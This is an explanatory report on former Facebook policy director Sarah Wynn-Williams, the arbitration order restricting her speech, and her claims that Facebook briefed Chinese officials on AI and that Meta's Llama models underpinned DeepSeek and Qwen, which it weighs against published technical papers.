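# Sarah Wynn-Williams's claims about Meta, AI and China

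## Who Sarah Wynn-Williams is, and the order that restricts what she can say

Sarah Wynn-Williams is a New Zealand lawyer and former diplomat who worked on public policy at Facebook (now Meta) from 2011 to 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir of those years, and on 9 April 2025 she testified about the company under oath to a subcommittee of the United States Senate. Most of her allegations concern censorship, user data and the treatment of staff, but she also alleges that Facebook briefed Chinese officials on artificial intelligence and that Meta's Llama models later helped Chinese developers. Meta disputes her account. Since March 2025 an arbitrator's order has barred her from criticising the company or promoting her book.

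According to *Complaint* (2026), her lawsuit against Meta, Wynn-Williams proposed her own job at Facebook. She had worked at the United Nations and at New Zealand's mission to the United States, and by 2009 she expected governments to fight over what people could say on the platform. In late 2010 she pitched a policy job to Marne Levine, a Facebook executive, who replied that the company had neither the time nor the resources for a "Facebook diplomat". Weeks later protesters in the Arab Spring were organising on Facebook, reporters wanted Mark Zuckerberg's views, and Levine called back. Wynn-Williams started on 5 July 2011 as a manager of global public policy and rose to director. In January 2017 her supervisor Joel Kaplan, then the vice president in charge of policy, put her temporarily in charge of China policy. She held that role for at most eight months, though she had also led the policy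 team for Asia and the Pacific.

Facebook dismissed Wynn-Williams on 24 August 2017. She alleges that Kaplan sexually harassed her for years and that Facebook fired her in retaliation, while she was collecting evidence against him. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, wrote in March 2025 that the company had fired her for "poor performance and toxic behavior", and that an investigation at the time had found her allegations misleading and unfounded. By her own account, she had long tried to avoid an investigation. Facebook closed its inquiry into Kaplan on 28 July 2017, having found no misconduct. Heidi Swartz, the company's senior employment lawyer, told Wynn-Williams that investigators would still consider whatever she sent. Four weeks later, Swartz dismissed her before she had sent anything. Swartz has since told a senator that Wynn-Williams raised the allegations only after learning that the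 company would no longer overlook her performance.

Her appraisals are consistent with either account. In February 2016 she received the highest rating available to her and a share grant at the top of the range. A year later Kaplan rated her "Meets Most Expectations", the lowest rating of her six years at the company. By then, compliance staff had already asked her about him. The *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which Wynn-Williams filed with the complaint, states that her reviews were above average throughout, but the complaint contradicts this.

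By 2022 she was running Frontier Technology, an initiative on the social effects of AI and data-driven systems at the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian non-profit. She now earns part of her living by speaking about AI, internet regulation and digital warfare. Her knowledge of AI since 2017 comes from her work as a policy specialist outside Meta.

### The memoir and the Senate hearing

The title *Careless People* comes from *The Great Gatsby*, where rich characters smash things up and leave others to clean up the mess. Wynn-Williams argues that a small circle around Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, gained power over the politics of countries without answering to anyone, and that much of the damage came from indifference. Her examples include hate speech in Myanmar that almost nobody at Facebook could read, beauty advertisements aimed at teenage girls who had just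 deleted a selfie, and the company's efforts to win over Beijing, which she says it called Project Aldrin. The book went on sale in the United States on 11 March 2025 and reached number one on the *New York Times* bestseller list that month.

Meta called the book a mix of out-of-date, previously reported claims about the company and false accusations about its executives. That statement used "false" only for what she wrote about individuals, and the age of the other claims is not evidence against them. But on 12 March, the day after the book came out, Stone called the whole book "false and defamatory". Some reviewers agreed that the book repeated previously reported claims. Katie Notopoulos wrote in *Business Insider* that the news had already covered the most damning episodes.

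A different criticism came from Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, who was Meta's head of public policy in Bangladesh, though not while Wynn-Williams was at the company. In a review for *Rest of World*, Diya called the book a courageous feat, but faulted Wynn-Williams for leaving out her own indifference when policymakers, civil society groups and colleagues outside the United States warned of serious harm. This criticism does not contradict the facts in the book, but it affects how to read them, because Wynn-Williams was a senior participant in much of what she describes and has reasons to blame her superiors.

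The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held the hearing, titled "A Time for Truth", four weeks after publication. Most of it concerned Facebook's dealings with the Chinese government and what its executives had told Congress about them. Wynn-Williams also made two claims about AI. She testified that Facebook had briefed Chinese officials on AI while seeking entry to their market, and that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight language models, had contributed to Chinese advances in AI, including those of the company DeepSeek.

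An open-weight model is one that others can download, run and modify because the developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. A company that keeps its parameters private can refuse a customer or cut one off, but once it publishes them it has no practical way to recall the copies, and someone in China can use them without dealing with the company. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, five and a half years after it dismissed Wynn-Williams, so only the first of her two claims concerns a period when she worked there.

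### The severance agreement and the emergency hearing

The restriction on Wynn-Williams's speech began with a severance agreement she signed on 7 September 2017, two weeks after her dismissal. In its non-disparagement clause, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Facebook, its staff, products or business, or the way her job had ended. The clause has no exception for true statements, but it allows good-faith opinions that she offers in later work if they are not disparaging. In return, Facebook promised not to disparage her. Both sides agreed that a private arbitrator, rather than a court, would decide disputes under the rules of the American Arbitration Association.

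On 6 March 2025 Meta's lawyers wrote to the publisher Macmillan and its imprint Flatiron Books, warning that they could be liable for defamation. The next day Meta filed for arbitration under the severance agreement, naming Wynn-Williams and both publishers, and asked for an emergency order to stop publication. To decide that request, the association appointed an emergency arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, who could act before anyone had been chosen to hear the full case.

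Gowen held the hearing on 11 March, the day the book came out. Macmillan attended, but Wynn-Williams did not. She says Meta sent notice only to a defunct email address from her old staff record, although its lawyers had used her working address to negotiate the severance agreement and used it again the day after the hearing to send her the result. Her lawyers describe the order as *ex parte*, meaning that the arbitrator heard only one side. That is accurate for Wynn-Williams, but Macmillan was there to argue its own position.

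On 12 March Gowen issued an interim award, a temporary order that applies until the arbitration ends. He ordered Wynn-Williams, and anyone she controls, to:

1. make no disparaging, critical or detrimental comment of the kind the severance agreement describes, whether or not she believes it to be true;
2. stop promoting *Careless People*;
3. stop publishing or distributing it, as far as that is in her power;
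4. refrain from repeating or amplifying her earlier criticisms, within the same limit;
5. retract those criticisms wherever they appear, again within that limit.

The first item keeps the exceptions in the severance agreement. Insurance Journal's *Meta Wins Halt to Promotion of Tell-All Book by Ex-Employee* (2025) reports that Gowen found Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss" without the order. He had no authority over the publishers, Macmillan and Flatiron, because neither had signed an agreement to arbitrate. The book therefore stayed on sale, although Wynn-Williams had to stop talking about it.

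Gowen was dealing with a breach of contract, to which truth is no defence, and according to the complaint he made no findings about the book's contents. Stone nevertheless announced that the ruling "affirms" that the book was false and defamatory and should never have been published. Truth would have been the central question in a defamation case, but Meta had not brought one by June 2026, when Wynn-Williams filed her suit.

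She asked Gowen to withdraw the order, and on 31 March 2025 he refused. In his reasons, as her lawyers quote them, he took the view that she could not talk even informally with American or European lawmakers, because they might repeat her allegations in public. Nine days later she testified to the Senate. Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek penalties for the testimony.

### What the $50,000 is for

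According to court papers, Meta is asking in the arbitration for $50,000 for each violation of the non-disparagement clause, as "liquidated damages", a sum that the parties to a contract agree in advance. Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chaired the hearing, described Meta as seeking $50,000 every time Wynn-Williams mentions Facebook. That overstates the claim, because a neutral mention would not violate the clause. But the clause covers anything critical or detrimental, so his description is close to the practical effect on someone whose subject is Meta's misconduct.

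Meta is demanding the $50,000 per violation, but no arbitrator had awarded it when Wynn-Williams sued in June 2026. Meta also wants compensatory and punitive damages, plus her earnings from any book sales it attributes to the violations. Doctorow (2026), in *Zuckerberg's increasingly bizarre war on whistleblowers*, puts the total demand at $111 million, which would equal 2,220 violations at $50,000 each if it included nothing else. Doctorow sides with Wynn-Williams, and her own lawyers write more vaguely of "untold millions".

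Meta has also sought a smaller penalty for breaches of Gowen's interim award. In March 2026 it asked the arbitrator who had taken over the case to fine her $1,500 for each breach, citing talks she had given in Britain. She says she mentioned neither Meta nor the book at any of them. According to her, Meta complained that other people there had mentioned, displayed or sold the book. One of Meta's lawyers had attended an event and taken photographs.

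On 12 March 2026 the new arbitrator confirmed that she could speak on subjects within her expertise, such as AI and digital warfare. On 22 April he added that she would probably breach the order if she knew, or should have known, that the book would be on sale where she was appearing and that her presence would encourage people to buy it. Her lawyers asked how this applied to the Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales where she was due to speak, but he declined to say.

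On 31 May 2026 Wynn-Williams sat silently through her panel at the Hay Festival, beside the journalist Carole Cadwalladr and the legal scholar Tim Wu. The organisers had agreed not to sell her book. The arbitrator had left her free to discuss technology policy, though accounts of the event tend to treat her silence as imposed by the order. She feared that Meta would hold her responsible for what the other panellists said, and she also describes her silence as a protest. The audience gave her a standing ovation. On 12 June Meta asked the arbitrator to penalise her further for the appearance, citing reports that sales of the book had risen afterwards, and to make her list her future engagements.

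### The federal lawsuit

On 25 June 2026 Wynn-Williams sued Meta in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 3:26-cv-06341), asking the judge to set aside the interim award and halt the arbitration. Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, which covers the August hearing, reports Meta's response that she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. She makes four main arguments, some stronger than others.

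She calls the order a prior restraint, a ban on speech before any court has found the speech unlawful. American courts almost never allow one. The First Amendment limits the state, but Meta and the arbitrator are private, so Wynn-Williams relies on the arbitration rules, which let an arbitrator grant only what a court could have granted. If no court could have issued Gowen's order, he exceeded his powers, and federal law allows a judge to set the award aside for that reason. But people can sign away a right to speak, so her case depends heavily on whether she validly did so in 2017. Her lawyers say Gowen never examined that question.

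She says that she did not, because she signed under duress. After the dismissal she needed health insurance for herself and two small children, and she was still suffering from complications of a birth that had nearly killed her the year before. Facebook also owed her more than $329,000 for expenses she had paid herself, including some of Zuckerberg's hotel rooms, and she had to sign to claim the money. She says that it then reimbursed about $18,000. The $780,000, her legal training, and her own lawyers' statement that she complied with the agreement for years all count against her claim of duress. A judge may well find that she accepted a hard bargain but was not coerced.

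The third argument is that Meta promised not to do this. In November 2018 Facebook announced that it would stop forcing sexual harassment claims into arbitration, and its head of personnel, Lori Goler, called the change "the right thing to do". In 2022 Meta's board told shareholders that the company did not require employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop staff discussing workplace conduct. Wynn-Williams, who had helped organise the shareholder proposal that the board was answering, says she relied on both statements when she decided to publish. But the 2018 announcement concerned claims that employees bring, and Meta brought this arbitration. The board was describing employment agreements, and hers is a severance agreement.

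Her fourth argument relies on the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which Congress passed in 2022. The Act lets a person who alleges harassment refuse to be bound by an arbitration agreement made before the dispute arose, and a court, not the arbitrator, decides whether it applies. Her critics can reply that the harassment she alleges came before the agreement of September 2017. She answers that the relevant dispute is the one over her disclosures, which began years later. She must also show that a claim about disparagement "relates to" sexual harassment. Parts of the book plainly relate to it, but the chapters on China do not. If she wins on this point, the arbitration stops altogether, which could leave her free to talk about China and AI.

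Her lawyers also cite a July 2024 decision in which the National Labor Relations Board struck down a milder non-disparagement term in another Meta separation agreement. Federal labour law does not protect supervisors, which is probably why the complaint emphasises how little authority she had. According to the complaint, she could not hire or approve budgets on her own judgment, and she led her teams in name only. This account is in tension with the access that gives her testimony its weight, although people can observe decisions they have no power to make.

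The order appears to have remained in force after the August hearing. The arbitrator had scheduled the full arbitration hearing for October 2026, but it is unclear whether he held it then or what the result was. In late November Wynn-Williams gave the annual Orwell lecture in London and told the audience she could not discuss her own case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report. On 4 December, Wilkins's *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (2026) still described her as gagged, though it wrongly places the clause in the paperwork she signed when she joined Facebook.

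### What the order does to the evidence

Wynn-Williams cannot freely explain or defend her claims about AI and China. She has turned down interviews with CNN, NPR, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, and invitations from the British and European parliaments. Journalists cannot simply ask her which officials attended a briefing or what the slides contained, and she risks a penalty if she replies when Meta contradicts her. Her silence since April 2025 therefore does not show that she has backed away from her claims. The order has also spared her the close questioning that a witness with a bestselling book would normally face, and the absence of that questioning does not make her claims stronger.

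Maitlis (2026), in *Emily Maitlis's diary*, accuses Meta of erasing a whistleblower instead of fighting her allegations. Meta has in fact publicly denied many of them, but it has avoided a forum that would have to decide whether they are true.

Her claims are on record in the memoir, her complaints to two federal agencies, her Senate testimony and her written answers to senators afterwards. She can now add to that record mainly through court filings. The complaint of June 2026 has a section on China, which covers censorship, access to users' data and the blocking of a Chinese dissident's account. It mentions neither the AI briefings nor Llama.

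## The claim that Facebook briefed Chinese officials on AI

In her prepared testimony, Wynn-Williams told the Senate that Facebook started briefing the Chinese Communist Party "as early as 2015", and that the briefings focused on "critical emerging technologies, including artificial intelligence". She said the "explicit goal" was to help China outcompete American companies. There is fairly good evidence that Facebook explained some of its technology to Chinese officials while it was asking them for permission to operate. The evidence that it briefed them on AI is thinner, and her claim about the goal rests on her interpretation of a sales pitch.

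### Project Aldrin

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. In 2014 Zuckerberg emailed senior executives that if they wanted more of the company's services in China within three years, they needed to start working on it intensively. That year he put together a team to develop a version of Facebook that could operate legally there. The company named the effort Project Aldrin, after the astronaut Buzz Aldrin. The email is one of the internal documents that Wynn-Williams attached to a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. Reporters reviewed those documents for the Washington Post's *Zuckerberg's Meta considered sharing user data with China, whistleblower alleges* (2025).

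Wynn-Williams testified that the company restricted the project to staff who needed to know about it, and that Zuckerberg led it more closely than anything else she worked on. He learned Mandarin, practised it every week with employees and travelled to China more than to any other country.

Beijing required censorship as a condition of entry. By 2015 Facebook had built a system that could automatically detect restricted terms and popular posts. Under one draft agreement, Hony Capital, a Chinese private-equity firm, would decide which posts were lawful, and Facebook agreed to hire at least 300 moderators. Wynn-Williams testified that any post with more than 10,000 views would go automatically to a "chief editor", who could also switch off the service in a region such as Xinjiang or around the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre. She said Facebook had activated the view counters in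 Hong Kong and Taiwan. But when a senator asked how far the chief editor's authority reached, she said only that the company had planned for it to cover both places. Radio Free Asia's *Facebook's Zuckerberg oversaw censorship tool for China* (2025) reports that she said Zuckerberg personally designed the tool, but she had agreed with a senator who attributed it to "Meta and Mark Zuckerberg".

The censorship tool is relevant to the AI claim because software that filters pictures has to recognise what is in them, and image recognition was among the most advanced uses of AI at the time. According to Wynn-Williams, Chinese officials tested the tool and wanted to be sure it could capture and filter images. The news site Domino Theory, summarising her book, lists facial recognition and photo tagging among the tools Facebook developed for Hony to use. To get a regulator's approval for such a system,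 a company would have had to explain how it worked. It is therefore plausible that Facebook gave officials some briefing on AI, even if it only wanted its product approved.

Facebook also discussed giving the Chinese government access to user data. In August 2014 a privacy employee wrote that, in exchange for permission to operate, the company would grant the government access to the data of Chinese users, including those in Hong Kong. The evidence about Americans' data is weaker. Wynn-Williams said in her prepared statement that she had watched executives decide to provide it. Under questioning she described a risk instead, saying that Facebook had considered placing servers in China to speed up the service and that those servers could not keep American and Chinese data apart. Asked whether Beijing could have reached Americans' data that way, she answered "potentially, yes". In her 2026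 lawsuit she alleges Zuckerberg's "readiness" to hand over such data, which is closer to her answer than to her prepared statement. Facebook itself never launched in China, so the plan did not take effect.

Several of these points rest on documents that Senator Hawley displayed at the hearing. He showed the privacy message, a staff chat about Facebook taking over the blocking of traffic that China already blocked, and notes of a meeting at which a Chinese official pressed the company to act against Guo Wengui, a Chinese businessman and dissident living in the United States. None of these documents was about AI. A week earlier, the Senate's investigations subcommittee had sent Zuckerberg a letter, which Capitol Releases reproduces, saying that internal records corroborated the accounts of Project Aldrin, the censorship tools and the user-data plan.

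### What she said about the briefings

The fullest account of the briefings is in the hearing record, which Lima-Strong (2025) published as *Transcript*. When Hawley asked what the briefings covered, Wynn-Williams named facial recognition, photo tagging, Facebook's live video service and internet infrastructure, including how to build effective data centres. She also mentioned the Open Compute Project, Facebook's scheme for sharing hardware designs, and said that five Chinese companies belonged to it. She said the people giving the briefings ranged from Zuckerberg and Sandberg to ordinary engineers.

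In her written answers to the Senate, *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she added that Meta had provided expertise on networking equipment for data centres, storage devices, rack designs, and general-purpose and GPU servers. GPUs are the chips developers use to train most AI models. She also wrote that it had provided "detailed briefing, demos, and testing" on facial recognition, photo tagging and AI. She gave no dates, participants or documents for any of these sessions.

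She was vague about AI itself. Hawley asked whether Facebook had briefed party members on it, and she said yes. He asked whether that had happened once or regularly, and she replied that this was "a great area of investigation for your committee". She had said shortly before that Facebook briefed party members "regularly", but she was talking about briefings in general. Charles Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the full Judiciary Committee, asked what AI information and technology the company had provided. She spoke about the talent Facebook employed and again suggested that the senators investigate. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, asked whether Facebook had shared facial recognition, AI models and other sensitive technologies with Chinese security officials. She did not answer yes or no, but said that Zuckerberg had wrapped himself in the American flag while building a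 business in China.

The interim award may have made her cautious, but she spoke freely about censorship and user data on the same day. It seems more likely that she knew AI was discussed but not in how much depth. She took over China policy only in January 2017, nearly two years after the briefings allegedly began, and she did not claim to the senators that she had sat in on one about AI. Democrats Abroad (2025), an organisation of American voters overseas, describes the relevant passage of her book as a review of Facebook documents. There she writes that the company gave Chinese officials detailed explanations of its algorithms, photo tagging and facial recognition, which she had thought were trade secrets that would never leave Facebook.

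The best support for the AI claim came five months after the hearing, in a letter to Zuckerberg. Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley (2025) wrote that, according to disclosures to Grassley's office, Facebook employees had planned in 2017 to meet officials of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The planned subjects were AI, Oculus virtual-reality headsets, content moderation and the interfaces that software systems use to exchange data. The senators asked Meta whether its staff had met the regulator. In March 2026 they complained that the company had still not fully answered (Grassley, Blackburn and Hawley, 2026).

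The letter does not establish that the planned meeting took place or describe what Facebook intended to tell the regulator about AI. The disclosures may also have come from Wynn-Williams herself. But the senators cite notes and documents held by committee staff. If these include a Facebook agenda from 2017, it would support her claim about AI without relying on her memory. The senators also cite a 2015 Facebook paper, "Aldrin Security Risks", which listed intellectual property among the traditional targets of Chinese espionage, so the company knew that its dealings with Beijing could put its technology at risk.

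Two senators attributed more to her than she said under oath. Grassley said in his opening remarks that, by her account, Facebook had briefed both the Chinese Communist Party and the People's Liberation Army on AI software. She did not mention the army in her testimony about the briefings or in her written answers. In one of his questions, Hawley described the company as briefing Chinese officials on Llama, which did not exist while she worked there.

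### A sales pitch or a transfer of technology

Grassley asked Wynn-Williams why Facebook would want China to beat American companies, and whether she had documents to prove it. She described papers that outlined a "value proposition" for the Chinese government. She said Facebook offered its technical expertise in them so that China would not have to rely on firms like Cisco or IBM. Her prepared testimony also quotes internal documents about helping China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream", a slogan of President Xi Jinping. She offered to give the committee the papers, but the senators did not display them.

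If the papers read as she described them, they would show that Facebook was willing to help China do without two American suppliers, which would be embarrassing for a company that now presents itself as America's defence against Chinese AI. But people who write sales pitches put in what they think the customer wants to hear. Facebook wanted access to the Chinese market, and when Hawley asked about the company's motive, Wynn-Williams said it was profit. "Helping China outcompete American companies" fairly describes what Facebook offered, but not why it made the offer, and the offer doesn't establish how much expertise Facebook delivered.

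Much of the hardware knowledge on her list was public. Facebook launched the Open Compute Project in 2011 to publish designs for servers and data centres, so that any manufacturer could build them and large buyers would depend less on branded equipment. It was therefore already encouraging everyone to replace Cisco or IBM hardware. Most of the list in her written answers consists of servers, storage, networking and racks, which are also the main categories of Open Compute designs. As for the GPU servers, Facebook announced one for AI, called Big Sur, in December 2015 and said it would release the design through the project. A Chinese company could have obtained these designs without a briefing.

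The company's AI researchers also published much of their work. In 2014 they described DeepFace, a system that was nearly as accurate as people at judging whether two photographs showed the same person. Some of Zuckerberg's efforts to court China were public too. He gave a speech in Mandarin at Tsinghua University in October 2015, and in March 2016 he discussed AI on stage with Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, at a government-backed conference in Beijing.

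None of this rules out a transfer of secrets. An engineer who explains a published design can pass on practical knowledge that is missing from the drawings, and a paper on facial recognition does not include the code or data of a working product. Wynn-Williams's book alleges that officials learned things that Facebook did not tell outsiders. Testing that claim would require comparing the briefing materials, which are not public, with what the company had published by then. The available evidence is consistent with detailed product demonstrations and hardware advice, but it does not show that Facebook handed over source code, trained models or unpublished research.

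The briefings also could not have covered the large language models at the centre of today's competition, which did not exist between 2015 and 2017. Facebook's AI at the time mostly recognised images, processed language and ranked posts. Wynn-Williams nevertheless draws a "straight line" from the briefings to Chinese military models based on Llama. That claim depends on what Chinese developers did with Llama, which Meta released years later.

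### Her complaints to regulators and shareholders

By the time she testified, Wynn-Williams had filed complaints with the SEC and the Justice Department, as well as a shareholder resolution asking Meta's board to investigate the company's activity in China. The Post reported in March 2025 that she had filed the SEC complaint "in April", presumably April 2024. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Sarah Wynn-Williams*, a profile by a group that supports whistleblowers, dates the resolution to 2022 and both complaints to early 2025. The Post's date for the SEC complaint is more reliable because its reporters had a copy of the 78-page document.

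The SEC can act against companies that mislead investors. According to the Post, the complaint alleges that executives "stonewalled and provided nonresponsive or misleading information" when investors and American regulators asked about China. It describes the censorship system, the negotiations over user data, the restrictions on Guo's account, and several social apps that Facebook covertly launched in 2017 through a Chinese company set up by an employee. The Post mentions briefings only when quoting Wynn-Williams, who said that Meta had kept the party informed of "the latest technological developments" and lied about it. It is unclear whether the complaint covers AI.

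She also accused executives of misleading Congress. In 2017 Colin Stretch, then Facebook's general counsel, told senators that the Chinese government had not pressured the company to block Guo's account. The meeting notes that Hawley displayed are hard to reconcile with that answer, although Facebook said it restricted the account because Guo had broken its content rules. In 2018 Zuckerberg wrote to Senator Patrick Leahy that, because China blocked Facebook, the company was "not in a position to know exactly" how the government would apply its content laws. By then Facebook had negotiated with Chinese officials for about four years and let them test a censorship tool. The word "exactly" may make the answer literally true, but it was misleading about how much the company knew. Both statements damage Meta's credibility on China, but they concern censorship and don't show that the company lied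 about AI.

Neither the SEC nor the Justice Department appears to have announced any action on the complaints. That is weak evidence against the complaints, since both agencies usually keep investigations confidential. In April 2025 Grassley asked Meta how many SEC investigations it had faced, another question it had not fully answered by March 2026. The shareholder resolution could not have passed without Zuckerberg's support, because he controls a majority of Meta's voting power.

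### Meta's reply and the $18 billion

Meta first responded to the AI claim before the book was published, when the British publisher was already advertising its account of briefings on "new technologies like artificial intelligence". According to ChannelNews' *Did Meta Help China Develop Censorship Tools?*, a spokesperson said the company had not seen the book, and cited Wynn-Williams's dismissal and a 2017 investigation. That investigation was about harassment and has no bearing on what Facebook told Chinese officials.

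Stone responded to the SEC complaint by saying that Meta's interest in China was "no secret" and that newspapers had reported it widely for a decade. "We ultimately opted not to go through with the ideas we'd explored," he said, adding that Zuckerberg had announced this in 2019. Semafor's *Meta braces for ex-Facebook employee's tell-all book* (2025) describes a document Meta circulated that lists earlier reports of many details in the memoir. Meta has a point about the censorship tool, which *The New York Times* first reported in 2016, according to Engadget's *Whistleblower complaint expands on claims that Facebook once built a censorship tool*. But earlier reporting on the tool does not rebut the claim about AI briefings.

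After the hearing, Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims". Ortutay (2025), *Meta whistleblower claims tech giant built $18 billion business by aiding China*, quotes the full statement, in which Meta repeated that Zuckerberg had been open about his interest in China and concluded that "we do not operate our services in China today." Meta did not say which of her claims were false, and it did not deny that its employees had briefed Chinese officials on AI or say what they had discussed.

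Wynn-Williams told the senators that the remark about not operating in China was a lie, because Meta has an $18.3 billion business there. The figure is accurate. Meta's accounts, which break down revenue by customers' addresses, show $18.35 billion from customers in China in 2024. This was about 11 per cent of Meta's total revenue of $164.5 billion, and only the United States brought in more. Nearly all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and its Chinese customers are mostly businesses that pay to reach people in other countries.

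Meta can therefore earn $18 billion from Chinese advertisers while Facebook and Instagram remain blocked in China, so its statement about its services is compatible with her figure. But the statement is incomplete, because readers could easily take it to mean that Meta has little business with China. Wynn-Williams also pointed to Oculus headsets, which she said the company had launched there in 2014. She goes too far, though, when she suggests in her prepared testimony that executives built the $18 billion business by secretly winning favour with Beijing. Chinese sellers were already buying Facebook advertisements through resellers a decade ago, even though Project Aldrin had not succeeded, and the company had given up on the project by 2019. The $18 billion is not evidence that the briefings took place or that they helped Meta's business.

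### The undersea cable

Wynn-Williams also testified that Meta had built a "physical pipeline" between the United States and China despite warnings that it would give the Communist Party a way to intercept Americans' messages. She said China lacked that access only because "Congress stepped in". Her description fits the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea cable between Los Angeles and Hong Kong that Facebook and Google announced in 2016 with a partner that later came under Chinese ownership.

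The executive branch decided to stop the Hong Kong link. In June 2020 Team Telecom, a committee of government departments led by the Justice Department, recommended that the Federal Communications Commission refuse permission for it. The committee warned that the link would expose American communications to collection by the Chinese government. Facebook and Google withdrew their application that August and applied instead to use only the branches to Taiwan and the Philippines, which the commission later approved. Wynn-Williams was wrong to credit Congress, which had no formal part in the decision, but the government saw much the same danger that she described.

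## The claim that Llama helped DeepSeek and China's military

Wynn-Williams's second claim about AI is that Llama helped Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and researchers working for China's military. Chinese developers did learn from Llama's design, and military researchers built a chatbot on a Llama model. But DeepSeek trained its main models itself, using a different design, and the Chinese company Alibaba trained its own Qwen models. The strongest version of her claim, that neither DeepSeek's model nor Qwen 3 would be possible without Llama, goes far beyond the source she cites.

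Llama came out years after Wynn-Williams left Facebook, so her claim depends on published evidence rather than what she saw. Plenty of evidence is available because DeepSeek and Alibaba have published long technical papers on how they made their models.

Wynn-Williams's claim grew stronger as she repeated it. In her prepared testimony, she said Llama had "contributed significantly" to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. Under questioning, according to Lima-Strong's transcript, she told Grassley that Llama was "part of what powers DeepSeek", and told Hawley it was "widely reported" that DeepSeek's model was "in part based on" Llama. In her written answers a few weeks later, she wrote that DeepSeek's model and Qwen 3 "are built on Meta's Llama AI model" and would not be possible without it. The first version could be true if DeepSeek's engineers had only read Meta's papers, but the last would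 require much more than that.

### What one model can take from another

A model's architecture specifies how many layers it has, what each layer calculates and how the layers connect. Anyone can copy an architecture from a paper, but a model with that architecture produces gibberish until someone trains it. In training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, also called weights, to make it better at predicting what comes next. Training is the expensive part, and Meta gives away the trained weights when it releases a Llama model.

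A developer who downloads those weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of new examples. The new model keeps most of what the old one learned. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This requires the other model's outputs but not its weights, and the two models can have different architectures. Developers often combine the methods by fine-tuning an existing model on a stronger model's outputs.

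"Built on Llama" normally means that a developer started from Llama's weights. Copying the architecture is a much smaller debt.

### DeepSeek

Llama's influence is clearest in DeepSeek's early work. In *DeepSeek LLM*, a paper from January 2024, the company wrote that the detailed design of its models largely followed Llama's. But it trained those models from scratch, rather than starting from Llama's weights, on two trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process).

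Much of the plan was not Meta's invention either. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, a study of how open-weight models differ from one another, notes that Llama combined choices from earlier papers and that Meta acknowledged this. Meta contributed by showing that the combination worked and by giving other people a capable model to use.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has a different design. It is a "mixture of experts", meaning that many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The largest Llama model at the time had 405 billion and used all of them for every token. V3 also compresses the information it must hold in memory as it writes. DeepSeek had already used both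 features in its previous model, V2.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. It could not have loaded Llama's weights directly into V3, because the two models' layers are structured differently. V3 does share some basic components with Llama, such as its method for encoding word order, but neither DeepSeek nor Meta invented that method.

DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, is V3 with further training. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company started from V3's base version and used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. When DeepSeek needed a model to write or check training examples, it says it used its own.

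DeepSeek then fine-tuned six smaller models that other companies had published. Four were Qwen models and two were Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training data was about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of them worked solutions from an intermediate version of R1. DeepSeek released the results under names such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which helps explain the confusion.

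Wynn-Williams's source for "built on" is an Amazon blog post about these smaller models, whose title refers to "DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama models". Distillation transferred reasoning ability from DeepSeek's model to Meta's. R1 had to be trained first, so the smaller models can't be evidence that it was built on Llama.

She does have a point about the two small models. The 800,000 examples come to about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens. Measured in tokens, Meta did more than 99.9 per cent of the training, and DeepSeek got two useful models without paying for that training. But the four Qwen versions show that DeepSeek had an alternative.

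If another company's model did contribute to V3, the published evidence points to OpenAI more than to Meta. DeepSeek acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally add such answers in the final phase of that training. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek has not published the data, and it could have used Llama to filter or generate text without reporting it. DeepSeek did publish V3's weights, so outsiders can check the architecture.

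### Qwen

Wynn-Williams gives no evidence that Qwen 3 depends on Llama. She cites a news article for the model's performance, and the Amazon post is about DeepSeek.

Alibaba's first Qwen report would have supported her argument better. In *Qwen Technical Report*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2023) say they adopted Llama's approach and list their modifications. But they trained their own weights on up to three trillion tokens and developed their vocabulary from one OpenAI had published. Fine-tuning Llama instead would have given Alibaba a model that was weak in Chinese. On C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese, Qwen's 14-billion-parameter model scored 72.1, while a Llama 2 model five times its size scored 50.1.

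Qwen 3, released in April 2025, still resembles Llama in its code. Türkoğlu compared the two in a widely used software library maintained by the company Hugging Face. Qwen 3's code for attention, the calculation that relates each word to others in the text, differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and an optional setting that is off by default. Llama is also by far the most reused source in the library, and 47 other architectures take at least one core block of code from it.

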